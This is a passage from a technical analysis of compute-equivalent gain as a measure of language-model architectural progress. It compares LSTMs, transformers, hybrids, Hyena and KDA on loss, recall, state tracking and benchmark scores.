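The published figures seem to use the year's compute as the transformer's budget, although the formal definition of f uses the old method's budget. Assuming that the largest training runs reached 2 × 10^23 operations in 2025 after growing 4.2-fold a year, the budget was about 2 × 10^18 in 2017 and 10^22 in 2023. If these are the transformer's budgets, the fitted curves give gains of about 78× for 2017 and 380× for 2023, close to the published figures. If they are the LSTM's budgets, the gains are only about 20× and 200×.

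Improving the balance between parameters and training text produces a second gain that depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula from the two recommendations, according to which correcting the balance saved almost nothing at 2017 compute budgets but about 3.5× at 2023 budgets. In a similar earlier calculation, Ho and colleagues found savings from 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 to 4× for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

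Gundlach and colleagues reach a total of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023 by combining these gains with the smaller improvements and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An earlier version of their study gave 6,930×, which later papers still cite. Both totals are well below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues obtained by extrapolating their average rate of progress over nearly the same period. Ho and colleagues noted that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data.

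The extrapolated figures are much less certain than the measured ones. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 estimate extends the transformer's curve to more than 50,000 times that compute. The LSTM's curve must extend even further, because an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute to match the transformer.

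Over such distances, small errors in the exponents can change the gain a lot. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%. When they kept the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though this method also changes the losses in the range they measured. The assumed value of E had much less effect.

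The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but this doesn't account for the possibility that better training would change the LSTM's curve. The LSTM had one layer at every size, and a two-layer version did worse at all scales tested, which supports that choice for small models but not necessarily for large ones. Transformers have had years of scaling and tuning work, but Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that more extensive tuning might reduce the gap.

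The 7.2× gain from Ho and colleagues is for models trained with 10^25 operations, while the similar 7.9× gain from Gundlach and colleagues is for models trained with roughly 10^15 or 10^16. At large scale the two studies disagree. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352×, far above the 45.7× upper end of the interval that Ho and colleagues give. Neither study includes an LSTM trained with nearly enough compute to settle the disagreement. The experiments are good evidence that the gain increases with scale among small models, but weak evidence for any particular value at the scale of 2023 models.

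### How the reference changes the measured rate of progress

A rate of progress expressed in CEG needs a reference method, and when gains depend on scale, the choice of reference can determine the rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that have the same design but use more training compute each year. Every model in the series has a gain of 2× over ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that reference is zero. But the gain over LSTMs rises every year, and would grow by about 75% a year with the exponents in the table and a 4.2-fold annual increase in compute.

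Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate relative to LSTMs measures how much compute a developer saves by not using an LSTM, and this saving grows with the compute budget. It doesn't show that developers are finding better methods or predict how much compute the next architecture will save compared with today's transformers.

The result can also depend on the level of performance used for the comparison. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. They had few models for each comparison, so noise may account for some of the difference. In image classification, Hernandez and Brown found similar halving times, 16 and 17 months, at two levels of accuracy.

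Excluding scale-dependent gains can change the estimated rate of efficiency progress by a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without additional compute. The model needs a rate of efficiency progress, and Tadepalli takes two estimates from earlier work, both expressed as continuous growth rates. The first is 0.99 per year, from Ho and colleagues. The second is 0.09 per year, from the earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, and counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, about 2.6× over eleven years. The revised study would hardly change the second estimate, because its total gain and its scale-dependent gains are both half as large, which leaves about 2.7×. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in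 Tadepalli's result, more than all the other inputs together.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats the past importance of scale-dependent methods as only weak evidence against forecasting algorithmic progress from past rates. If developers keep finding methods with better exponents, past rates may still be a useful guide. But if the move from LSTMs to transformers was exceptional, much of the measured progress came from using more compute with an architecture from 2017.

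## Compute-equivalent gain calculated skill by skill

A skill-specific CEG compares two methods on one skill in place of overall loss. If C_old(p) and C_new(p) are the amounts of training compute that the two methods need to reach a score of p on that skill, then

skill-specific CEG at p = C_old(p) / C_new(p)

A factor below 1 means the new method is less efficient than the old one at this skill. As with overall loss, there is no factor if the old method can't reach p. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio at equal loss and call it the "compute multiplier" in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

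Drawing both curves takes many training runs, and for most skills researchers have published only a few points. These often give only a lower bound on the factor, or show only whether it is above or below 1.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues recorded how many training tokens Olmo Hybrid needed to match the final pretraining results of Olmo 3. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. A 35% saving means that the hybrid needed 65% as many tokens as Olmo 3, so Olmo 3 needed 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as many as the hybrid.

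| Measure | Tokens saved by the hybrid | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 35% | 1.54× |
| MMLU | 49% | 1.96× |
| Six other benchmarks | 19% to 58% | 1.23× to 2.38× |

These factors assume that both models use the same compute per token. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, so estimating compute as C ≈ 6ND would lower each factor by about 3%.

Differences in training matter more. The hybrid caught up partway through its run, while its learning rate was still well above its final value. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls, so a run planned to end at that point would probably have done better, and the true factors may be higher. On the other hand, the hybrid trained on an improved data mix, which Merrill and colleagues took from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Better data can have an effect of this size. Chen and colleagues estimated that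 one of their models needed 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark scores when trained on general web text instead of educational web pages.

Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in a hybrid run on the original data mix. They also fitted scaling laws to smaller models trained on identical data. These laws predict a token saving of 1.68× for 7-billion-parameter models, close to the observed 1.54×, but the 95% interval runs from 0.91× to 3.47×.

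The final scores differ in direction as well as size. Mid-training is a short second stage on selected data:

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
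| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code and general question answering, so its factor for these skills was below 1. The final scores don't determine how far below. If Olmo 3 had reached the hybrid's code score of 17.1 after 4 of its 6 trillion tokens, the factor would be 0.67.

Mid-training reversed both deficits. Each run used only 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, but code scores rose by 12.5 points for Olmo 3 and 15.8 for the hybrid. Code scores therefore depend heavily on the last data a model is trained on, and a 2.5-point gap after pretraining is weak evidence of how much pretraining compute an architecture saves. The mid-training recipes also differed, since the hybrid used a doubled batch size and merged the results of two runs.

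How code ability is measured may also matter. The code tests in the table run the programs a model writes and check the results. In the smaller controlled runs, Merrill and colleagues instead measured how well each model predicted correct answers, and by that measure the hybrid was ahead on code, mathematics and question answering.

New differences between the models appeared with further training. After fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU and Olmo 3 scored 74.9, but Olmo 3 did better on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, scoring 69.6 to the hybrid's 66.2. After a later stage that trained the models on preferred answers, Olmo 3 scored 20.4 on the 2025 AIME, twice the hybrid's 10.2. Merrill and colleagues had developed the fine-tuning recipe for Olmo 3, and they expect data adapted to the hybrid to improve its results.

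### Long texts

On RULER, the set of artificial long-text tests, the factor changes sides as the text gets longer. Both models first had extra training on long texts. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales a model's encoding of position, and Merrill and colleagues tried the hybrid both with YaRN and with DroPE, which removes the encoding:

| Text length (tokens) | Olmo 3, YaRN | Hybrid, YaRN | Hybrid, DroPE |
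|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The released hybrid uses DroPE and leads by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. With the same position method as Olmo 3, it leads by 6.0 points, so more than half of the advantage comes from changing the position method.

Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces these layers with Gated DeltaNet. Olmo 3 is ahead at 4,000 tokens, when the window still covers the whole text, but the hybrid is ahead at 8,000, when it no longer does. The comparison therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet layers carry distant information better than windowed attention. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better than either.

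It is also unclear how to convert these scores into a compute-equivalent gain. Nobody has measured how much more pretraining Olmo 3 would need to score 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, or whether more pretraining would help much at that length.

### Recall in Hyena and a small transformer

The models that Arora and colleagues trained in 2023 allow a rough calculation for recall. Loss is measured separately on AR-hits, the tokens that complete a rare word pair already seen in the context, so we can calculate a compute-equivalent gain for those tokens alone. The table compares the 125-million-parameter transformer with two sizes of Hyena, all trained on 10 billion tokens. The last column gives the compute that Hyena would need to match the transformer, as a multiple of the transformer's compute.

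| Tokens | Loss of Hyena, 158 million | Loss of Hyena, 358 million | Loss of transformer, 125 million | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.40 | 1.3× |
| AR-hits | 1.61 | 1.34 | 0.77 | about 10× |
| All others | 2.51 | 2.38 | 2.52 | 0.9× |

These factors follow from the operation counts that Arora and colleagues give for each model, if Hyena's loss falls by the same amount every time its compute doubles. Going from the smaller Hyena to the larger one roughly doubles the compute and lowers the overall loss by 0.14 nats. Matching the transformer's overall loss takes a little over a third of that drop, or about 1.3 times the compute. On AR-hits, Hyena's loss would have to fall by 0.84 nats, about three times the drop between the two Hyenas on AR-hits. The 10× figure therefore extrapolates well beyond the models in the table.

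Comparing the largest Hyena with the smallest transformer suggests that even 10× is too low. By C ≈ 6ND,

- the transformer used 6 × 73 million × 10 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10^18 operations;
- Hyena used 6 × 1.4 billion × 50 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

Hyena had about 96 times as much compute as the small transformer, but its perplexity on AR-hits was still worse, at 3.43 against 2.41. The compute-equivalent gain at this level of recall is therefore more than about 96×. Hyena's overall perplexity was far better, at 9.65 against 12.99, so the gain for overall loss at the small transformer's level must be less than about 96×.

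This result may be unreliable because the large Hyena was a surprisingly weak model. With about 20 times the compute of the 358-million-parameter Hyena, it reduced overall loss by only 0.04 nats. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers would predict a drop of about 0.4 nats. A transformer with 360 million parameters had a lower overall perplexity than the large Hyena (9.44 against 9.65) with about a nineteenth of the compute. That would put the factor for overall loss above 19×, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.3× from the smaller models. Perhaps the large run used a poor learning rate, to which Hyena is very sensitive, or the test conditions differed.

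Leaving out the large run gives a safer bound. The 73-million-parameter transformer also did better on AR-hits than the 358-million-parameter Hyena, with a perplexity of 2.41 compared with 3.83 after training on the same amount of text. This puts the recall factor above about 5×, still several times the factor for overall loss.

These factors are for a gated convolution from 2023 and don't carry over to newer fixed-state models such as KDA, whose deficit on AR-hits is much smaller. Repeating the calculation for KDA would require a series of KDA models of different sizes, which no one has published.

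### When no amount of compute is enough

Suppose a test requires a model to remember a list of random items, and a fixed-state model has room for only half of them. More training may teach the model to fill its memory, but it can't raise the score above 50%, apart from lucky guesses. A transformer doesn't have this limit as long as its cache holds the whole list.

The transformer's factor depends on the score chosen for the comparison. It may be modest at 30%, but it rises as the target approaches 50%, because the fixed-state model has to use its memory closer and closer to perfectly. Above 50% the factor is undefined, though it is reasonable to call it infinite if the extra compute can go only into more training of the same model.

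In practice developers also spend extra compute on larger models, which usually have larger memories. How fast the memory grows depends on the design. In a linear-attention layer of width d, with heads that each have a key and value size of h, the memory has d × h entries. The layer has roughly 12d² parameters. If developers make models deeper in proportion to their width and keep h fixed, then

- parameters grow as d³, because there are more layers and each is larger;
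- memory grows as d²;
- compute grows as d⁶, if training text grows in proportion to parameters.

Memory therefore grows as the cube root of compute, so a list twice as long takes eight times the compute. If the heads grow with the width instead, memory grows in proportion to parameters, so a list twice as long takes four times the compute.

For example, the 340-million-parameter models of Lindqvist and Orvieto could hold about 73,000 items at best. A list of a million items is 13.7 times as long. A model that could hold it would need about 2,600 times the compute (13.7³) under the first design rule and about 190 times (13.7²) under the second. Under both rules, the factor is finite for any given list but grows without limit as lists get longer. The transformer also needs more compute for attention over longer texts, but this grows much more slowly than the cube of the length.

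Developers can also enlarge only the heads, which adds memory but few parameters. An estimate of how many times a transformer's compute a fixed-state model needs to recall long lists is therefore incomplete without a rule for how the model's memory grows.

### State tracking, where recurrent models need less data

Recurrent models have an advantage at some skills. One is state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step, such as the position on a chessboard as the moves are read out. A recurrent model can apply the same update after every move. A transformer instead computes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and attention has no simple way to combine a long series of changes in the right order.

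Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training examples different architectures need to learn such tasks. In one task, the model reads a series of numbers and gives their sum modulo m (the remainder after dividing by m). With m = 2, this is parity, or whether the number of ones is odd. The researchers searched for the smallest training set on which at least one run brought the loss on new examples below 0.0001, trying three learning rates and five random seeds at each size. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

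The experiments also varied what the model learned to write: the final answer only, all the running totals after reading the whole series, or each running total as soon as it had read the corresponding number. For the numbers 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals modulo m are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

| Task | Output | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, up to 5 numbers | Final answer | 37 examples | 16 |
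| Parity, up to 10 numbers | Final answer | 549 | 21 |
| Parity, up to 20 numbers | Final answer | Never learned | 64 |
| Parity, up to 30 numbers | Final answer | Never learned | 54 |
| Sum modulo 5, up to 20 numbers | Totals after the series | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Sum modulo 5, up to 20 numbers | Total at each number | 2 million | 80 |

On parity with up to 10 numbers, the transformer needed 26 times as many examples as the LSTM. On longer series, the transformer failed with every training set the researchers tried, so there is again no finite factor, but this time the LSTM is ahead. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because the six-layer transformer and the LSTM, which had one much wider layer, each had about 4.7 million parameters.

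The output format can change which model needs fewer examples. For sums modulo 5, the LSTM needed 40 times as many examples as the transformer when the totals came after the series, but the transformer needed 25,000 times as many when each total came immediately. Writing the totals afterwards requires the LSTM to recall numbers it has already read, whereas the transformer can look them up and build each total on the last one it wrote. If each model uses the format that suits it best, the transformer needs about 21 times as many examples as the LSTM.

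These factors compare amounts of data, not compute. A run could repeat a small set of examples many times, for up to 250,000 training steps, and the published figures don't include how many steps each run needed.

To find out why transformers needed so much data, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a model trained on all lengths at once with separate models for each length. They divided the total number of examples the separate models used by the number the joint model used. A result above 1 means learning one length helps with the others. LSTMs scored well above 1 in the formats that suited them. When the totals came after the series, the transformer scored 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. It seems to have learned a different method for each length.

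Mamba behaved more like the transformer than like the LSTM, so a fixed-size memory alone doesn't bring this advantage. The update rule also has to be able to represent the changes. The delta rule multiplies the existing memory by the matrix I − βkk^T. If the key k is a unit vector in the direction (1, −1) and the memory holds the numbers 3 and 5, an update with β = 1 replaces both with their average, 4, and an update with β = 2 swaps them. Standard Gated DeltaNet keeps β below 1, and Merrill and colleagues doubled the range so that Olmo Hybrid's layers can swap stored values.

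All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. It is unknown how much ordinary text depends on long chains of updates, and Ebrahimi and colleagues leave more realistic cases, such as code execution, to later work.

### Problems that only hybrids solve

A program can require both state tracking and recall. Suppose it defines a long list of bits, stores five positions in the list under the names a to e, swaps these values many times, and then returns the bit at position a. Merrill and colleagues call this state-based recall. They proved that a hybrid can solve it for lists and series of swaps of any length, with the layer types in either order. The recurrent layers can track the swaps before attention looks up the bit, or attention can look up all five bits before the recurrent layers swap them.

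Neither parent architecture can do this at every length. A recurrent model runs out of memory for the list, and a fixed-depth transformer can't track the swaps, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits is true.

Small four-layer models gave results in line with the theory. These are the accuracies of the best runs at the hardest setting:

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Guessing |
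|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five variables through 128 updates | 23% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Look up one of 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 50% |
| Both together | 54% | 64% | 100% | 50% |

At this length, the hybrid has no measurable factor over either parent on the combined task, because both parents stayed close to guessing in runs of up to 200,000 training steps. But this doesn't prove that they would also fail with more compute. Merrill and colleagues attribute Gated DeltaNet's weak recall to its limited memory, but 128 bits is very little to store in a memory that probably held at least 65,000 numbers. The model's problem here must have been learning to use its memory, which more or better training might solve. Similarly, a transformer can handle a limited number of updates if it has more layers, or if it memorises common cases, which takes more parameters and data. The factor is certain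 to be undefined only when the test has no length limit.

Large differences on such tests may barely affect average prediction. When Merrill and colleagues kept β in its standard range, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 100% to 36% at following 128 updates and from 100% to 57% on the combined task. But at 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without the wider range predicted the answers to ordinary benchmarks almost equally well, at 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte of text (lower is better). By this measure, the wider range has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1×.

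### How scoring and prompts change the factor

Chen and colleagues found that factors based on accuracy are less stable than factors based on loss. They compared a standard transformer with one that grows deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers, and trained both on the same text. Based on loss, the growing model had a factor of 1.8× at about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. They also estimated the compute each model would need to match various GPT-3 models on CORE, a collection of 22 benchmark tasks, which gave factors of 2.5× to 3.5×.

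Part of the difference may be real. At equal loss, the growing model tended to give correct benchmark answers a higher probability than the standard model did, most clearly on bracket matching and several reading-comprehension tasks. But the accuracy-based factors varied more from one model size to the next.

The error in a compute-equivalent gain depends partly on how steeply the score rises with compute. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, an error of one point changes the gain by a factor of 10^(1/10), or 1.26. If accuracy rises by only 2 points, the same error changes the gain by a factor of 10^(1/2), or 3.2. On some CORE tasks, the score didn't rise consistently. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second score from the 17 tasks on which the standard transformer ended at least two points above guessing and tended to improve with more training.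 They also repeated each evaluation with different worked examples in the prompt.

Strict scoring makes the slope problem worse. In CORE's free-text tasks, an answer counts only if every token is right. On ten-token answers with independent errors, a model with 50% accuracy per token would score about 0.1% and one with 30% would score 0.0006%, so a thousand-question test could hardly distinguish them. Chen and colleagues instead use the average loss on the correct answer, which is smoother because it can fall before the model gets any complete answer right.

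Counting only fully correct answers doesn't always change the compute-equivalent gain. If two models make the same kinds of errors, the compute at which they tie per token is also the compute at which they tie on whole answers. The gain changes when their errors are distributed differently across answers. Waleffe and colleagues saw fuzzy memory in Mamba, which gets many digits right but few whole phone numbers, so strict scoring would give the transformer a larger gain.

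Prompts can have an equally large effect. When the models of Waleffe and colleagues answered MMLU questions by letter, Mamba-2 needed between 1.1 and 3.5 trillion training tokens to match the transformer's score after 1.1 trillion. The transformer's factor in this format was therefore between 1× and 3.2×, ignoring other changes in the longer run. When the prompt contained only the question, the two models scored about the same, which suggests a factor near 1×. A model that learns to answer by letter sooner can score higher even if it knows no more than the other. The hybrid's 1.96× on MMLU could include some of this effect.

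The software that runs the model can also affect its scores. Merrill and colleagues found that the fine-tuned hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they turned off two common speed optimisations. When they stored the model's recurrent memory at higher precision, they could turn one of the optimisations back on and still get similar scores, so the drop probably came from rounding errors that built up in that memory from token to token.

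## The argument that one loss-based number misdescribes architectural progress

Suppose a new architecture and a transformer reach the same loss with the same training compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the new architecture is then 1, even if it is much worse at retrieving information from its context. Cases like this support an argument against measuring architectural progress by loss alone:

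1. If two architectures reach equal loss with equal compute, the loss-based CEG of one over the other is 1.
2. Architectures matched in this way can differ greatly at a skill such as recall.
3. That skill matters to what people can do with the models.
4. No change in the amount of training compute removes the difference.
5. A loss-based CEG therefore leaves out part of what changed between the two architectures.

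### Equal loss means a factor of 1

The first step follows from the definition, but only for gains calculated from loss and only at the compute budget where the losses are equal. Gundlach and colleagues' definition works with any fixed measure of performance, so the same two architectures can have a CEG of 1 for loss and 10 for recall. The argument is therefore an objection to relying on loss, not to the idea of CEG.

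CEG avoids a problem that affects many other comparisons, which is that the conclusion depends on the measure chosen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the question of whether models trained on a fixed budget will catch up with models whose budgets keep growing. The gap in success rate on tasks of a fixed length will vanish, because no model can exceed 100%, but the gap in the longest task a model can complete may persist or grow. The paper also notes that loss is hard to translate into usefulness, because it describes information rather than performance on a real task.

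A CEG depends only on which models score equally. Replacing loss with perplexity, or accuracy with the error rate, changes the apparent size of a gap but not which models score equally, so the CEG stays the same. Giving some tokens more weight than others changes the CEG because different models then score equally.

### Whether the loss already shows the recall gap

Few published pairs of models have exactly equal losses, and a defender of loss as a measure can reply that the small remaining difference is the recall gap. In the 2023 comparison by Arora and colleagues, AR-hits explained most of the 0.05-nat difference in loss between Hyena and the transformer. The recall problem did show up in the loss, so it would also show up in a CEG calculated from that loss.

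This reply fails for some newer models. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, KDA's overall loss was about 0.018 nats lower than the transformer's, but it was 0.12 nats worse on AR-hits. A loss-based CEG would therefore show KDA as an improvement without showing that its recall was worse.

How large an improvement depends on the assumed scaling curve. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, the transformer needs

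(2.364 / 2.347)^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.16

times as much compute to match KDA, or 16% more. This version assumes that loss can fall to zero. With an irreducible loss E and an exponent p, the factor becomes

[(L_transformer − E) / (L_KDA − E)]^(1/p)

The table also converts the 0.002 nats that KDA's weakness on AR-hits adds to its average loss:

| Assumed curve | Exponent | Irreducible loss | 0.018 nats | 0.002 nats |
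|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple power law | 0.05 | 0 | 16% more compute | 2% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 1.69 | 19% | 2% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1.9 | about 50% | 5% |

The same difference in loss corresponds to more compute if the irreducible loss is higher, because the difference is then a larger share of the loss that training can still remove, and to less compute if the exponent is higher. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of the irreducible loss from 1.68 to 2.01 nats for different collections of web text. With their exponent of 0.093, the first answer is about 32% at the low end of that range and about 73% at the high end. In practice the two constants come from the same fit, so they can't vary independently. None of these curves was fitted to the text and tokenizer that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, so the percentages are rough.

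Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Merrill and colleagues trained each architecture at 35 combinations of model size and training length. At 10^22 operations, their fits predict a loss 0.042 nats lower for the hybrid than for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Assuming an exponent of 0.05, this corresponds to a CEG of about 1.4×, with an interval from 0.6× to 3.5×.

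The last column of the table shows that, measured by loss alone, giving KDA the transformer's recall would be equivalent to between 2% and 5% of the training compute. The loss does reflect the gap in recall, but in proportion to how often the affected tokens occur, and AR-hits make up only 1.7% of this text.

The scaling study by Merrill and colleagues provides another example. Its fitted curves predict that a pure Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention, would need more training text than a transformer at 1 billion parameters but about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. Yet small Gated DeltaNet models were much worse than transformers at looking up one of 128 bits. This is weaker evidence than the KDA example because the small models were trained separately on artificial data, and the 70-billion-parameter figure is extrapolated from models of at most about 1 billion.

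### Prompt format and practical value

A recall gap matters only if it affects what people use models for, and benchmarks can exaggerate it by rewarding a particular prompt format. KDA and the transformer scored about the same on questions in their original wording, and differed clearly only when the prompt repeated the exact words before the answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar sensitivity when they hid numbers, codes and pairs of words in long texts. Adding a colon to the end of the prompt raised KDA's accuracy from 37.2% to 45.9%. Extra recall training in the last fifth of the run, without the colon, raised it only to 39.3%, so the score doesn't measure memory alone.

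KDA also used context better than the transformer in some cases. When a rare token reappeared within 511 tokens but after a different word, KDA's loss was 0.11 nats lower. The transformer's advantage seems to be mostly in finding exact matches.

But many practical tasks require copying text exactly. A model editing a program has to repeat variable names, and one filling in a form from a document has to copy dates and reference numbers. Small differences in loss per token also add up over an answer. If KDA's deficit of 0.33 nats on distant AR-hits applied to every token of a three-token name, the transformer would be 2.7 times as likely as KDA to produce the whole name.

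The near tie on questions may not last in stronger models either. Both models were small and probably missed most answers because they didn't find the relevant passage. A model that found the right passage more often would more often have to retrieve something from it, so a weakness in retrieval should cause more errors. The small models' similar scores neither confirm nor refute this prediction.

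Multiple-choice exams are weaker evidence that the gaps matter, because Mamba-2's large deficit on MMLU depended on the answer format and nearly disappeared with more training.

### Loss as a predictor of ability

A broader defence of loss is that it predicts performance on other tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that model size makes little difference to how a GPT-type model's loss on one text relates to its loss on others. Liu and colleagues argued in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) that models with equal loss can perform differently on later tasks, depending on how training reached that loss. Neither study compared transformers with fixed-state models.

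Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did make that comparison, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the E terms are the lowest losses achievable on each kind of data, and K and κ come from the fit. If two architectures follow the same curve, equal loss on text implies equal loss on the test. The researchers found that changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while replacing a Llama or GPT transformer with Mamba hardly moved it. They concluded that developers can choose an architecture for training efficiency without harming performance on other tasks. If that were generally true, a loss-based CEG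 would be enough.

They also compared individual models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion training tokens. Lower is better in every column, and each cell gives Mamba first and Llama second:

| Training data | Loss on that data | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 5.27 / 5.73 | 2.14 / 2.24 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 / 2.75 | 6.07 / 5.96 | 4.51 / 4.46 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
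| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 6.34 / 6.25 | 5.04 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

Switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised the averages by 0.7 to 0.9, while switching architecture changed them by at most 0.16. The architectures differed more on individual tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's, even though both models had trained on FineWeb-Edu and predicted its text equally well.

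The choice of tests limits the conclusion much more. All nine benchmarks consist mainly of short questions about general knowledge and common sense, and the models saw no worked examples. The prompts also used the cloze format, which leaves out the answer options. This was the only MMLU format in which the Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues had initially kept up with the transformer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested neither copying nor retrieval from a document. Their study is good evidence that loss predicts how much a model knows, whatever its architecture, but it doesn't show whether loss predicts how well a model uses its context. The results for KDA suggest that loss doesn't predict this.

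The researchers thought other architectures were unlikely to change the relation much, since Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the main families. But they mention an exception from earlier work, which found that gradually adding layers during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy. This is consistent with what Chen and colleagues later saw in their growing transformer.

Benchmark results over time also suggest that progress doesn't raise all skills by the same factor. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones.

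On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, it did so to within about 2 percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics, newer models did better than the curve predicted. The best results for a given amount of compute improved in mathematics but stayed nearly the same elsewhere, so no single factor can describe both. The improvement could come from training data and fine-tuning as well as architecture. Zhang and colleagues note that a new family of architectures could also shift the curves.

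### Why greater expressive power might lower the loss

Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect loss to reflect new abilities. They wanted to explain why a hybrid that can solve certain artificial problems should also predict ordinary text better. Their starting point is the quantization model of scaling laws, which treats language modelling as a collection of many separate tasks:

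- Each token depends on exactly one task, and a few tasks are common while most are rare. The frequency of the k-th most common task is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).
- A model can learn a task once it has seen enough tokens that depend on it.
- Learning a task lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount.

Although the model learns each task in one step, the average loss over thousands of tasks falls smoothly as a power law. Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can't express a share ε of the tasks. It may still approximate such a task by memorising common cases, but this takes more parameters and examples, or leaves a higher loss.

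In the simplest version, the architecture eventually predicts these tasks just as well but needs T′ relevant tokens for each instead of T. The loss caused by limited training data is then proportional to

[(1 − ε) T^q + ε T′^q] × D^(−q), where q = α/(α + 1)

Suppose that ε is 10%, an inexpressible task needs ten times as many examples, and q is 0.22, the exponent in the fits. The bracket is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 10^0.22 = 1.066 times what it would be if the architecture could express every task, so the architecture needs 1.066^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.34 times as much text to make up the difference. Better expressive power therefore acts like multiplying the training data by a constant, and it doesn't change the exponent.

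The measurements fit this pattern. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. From that difference alone, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much training text to reach the same loss. Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in the irreducible loss. Such a difference would have suggested that the transformer can't learn some tasks however much text it is trained on.

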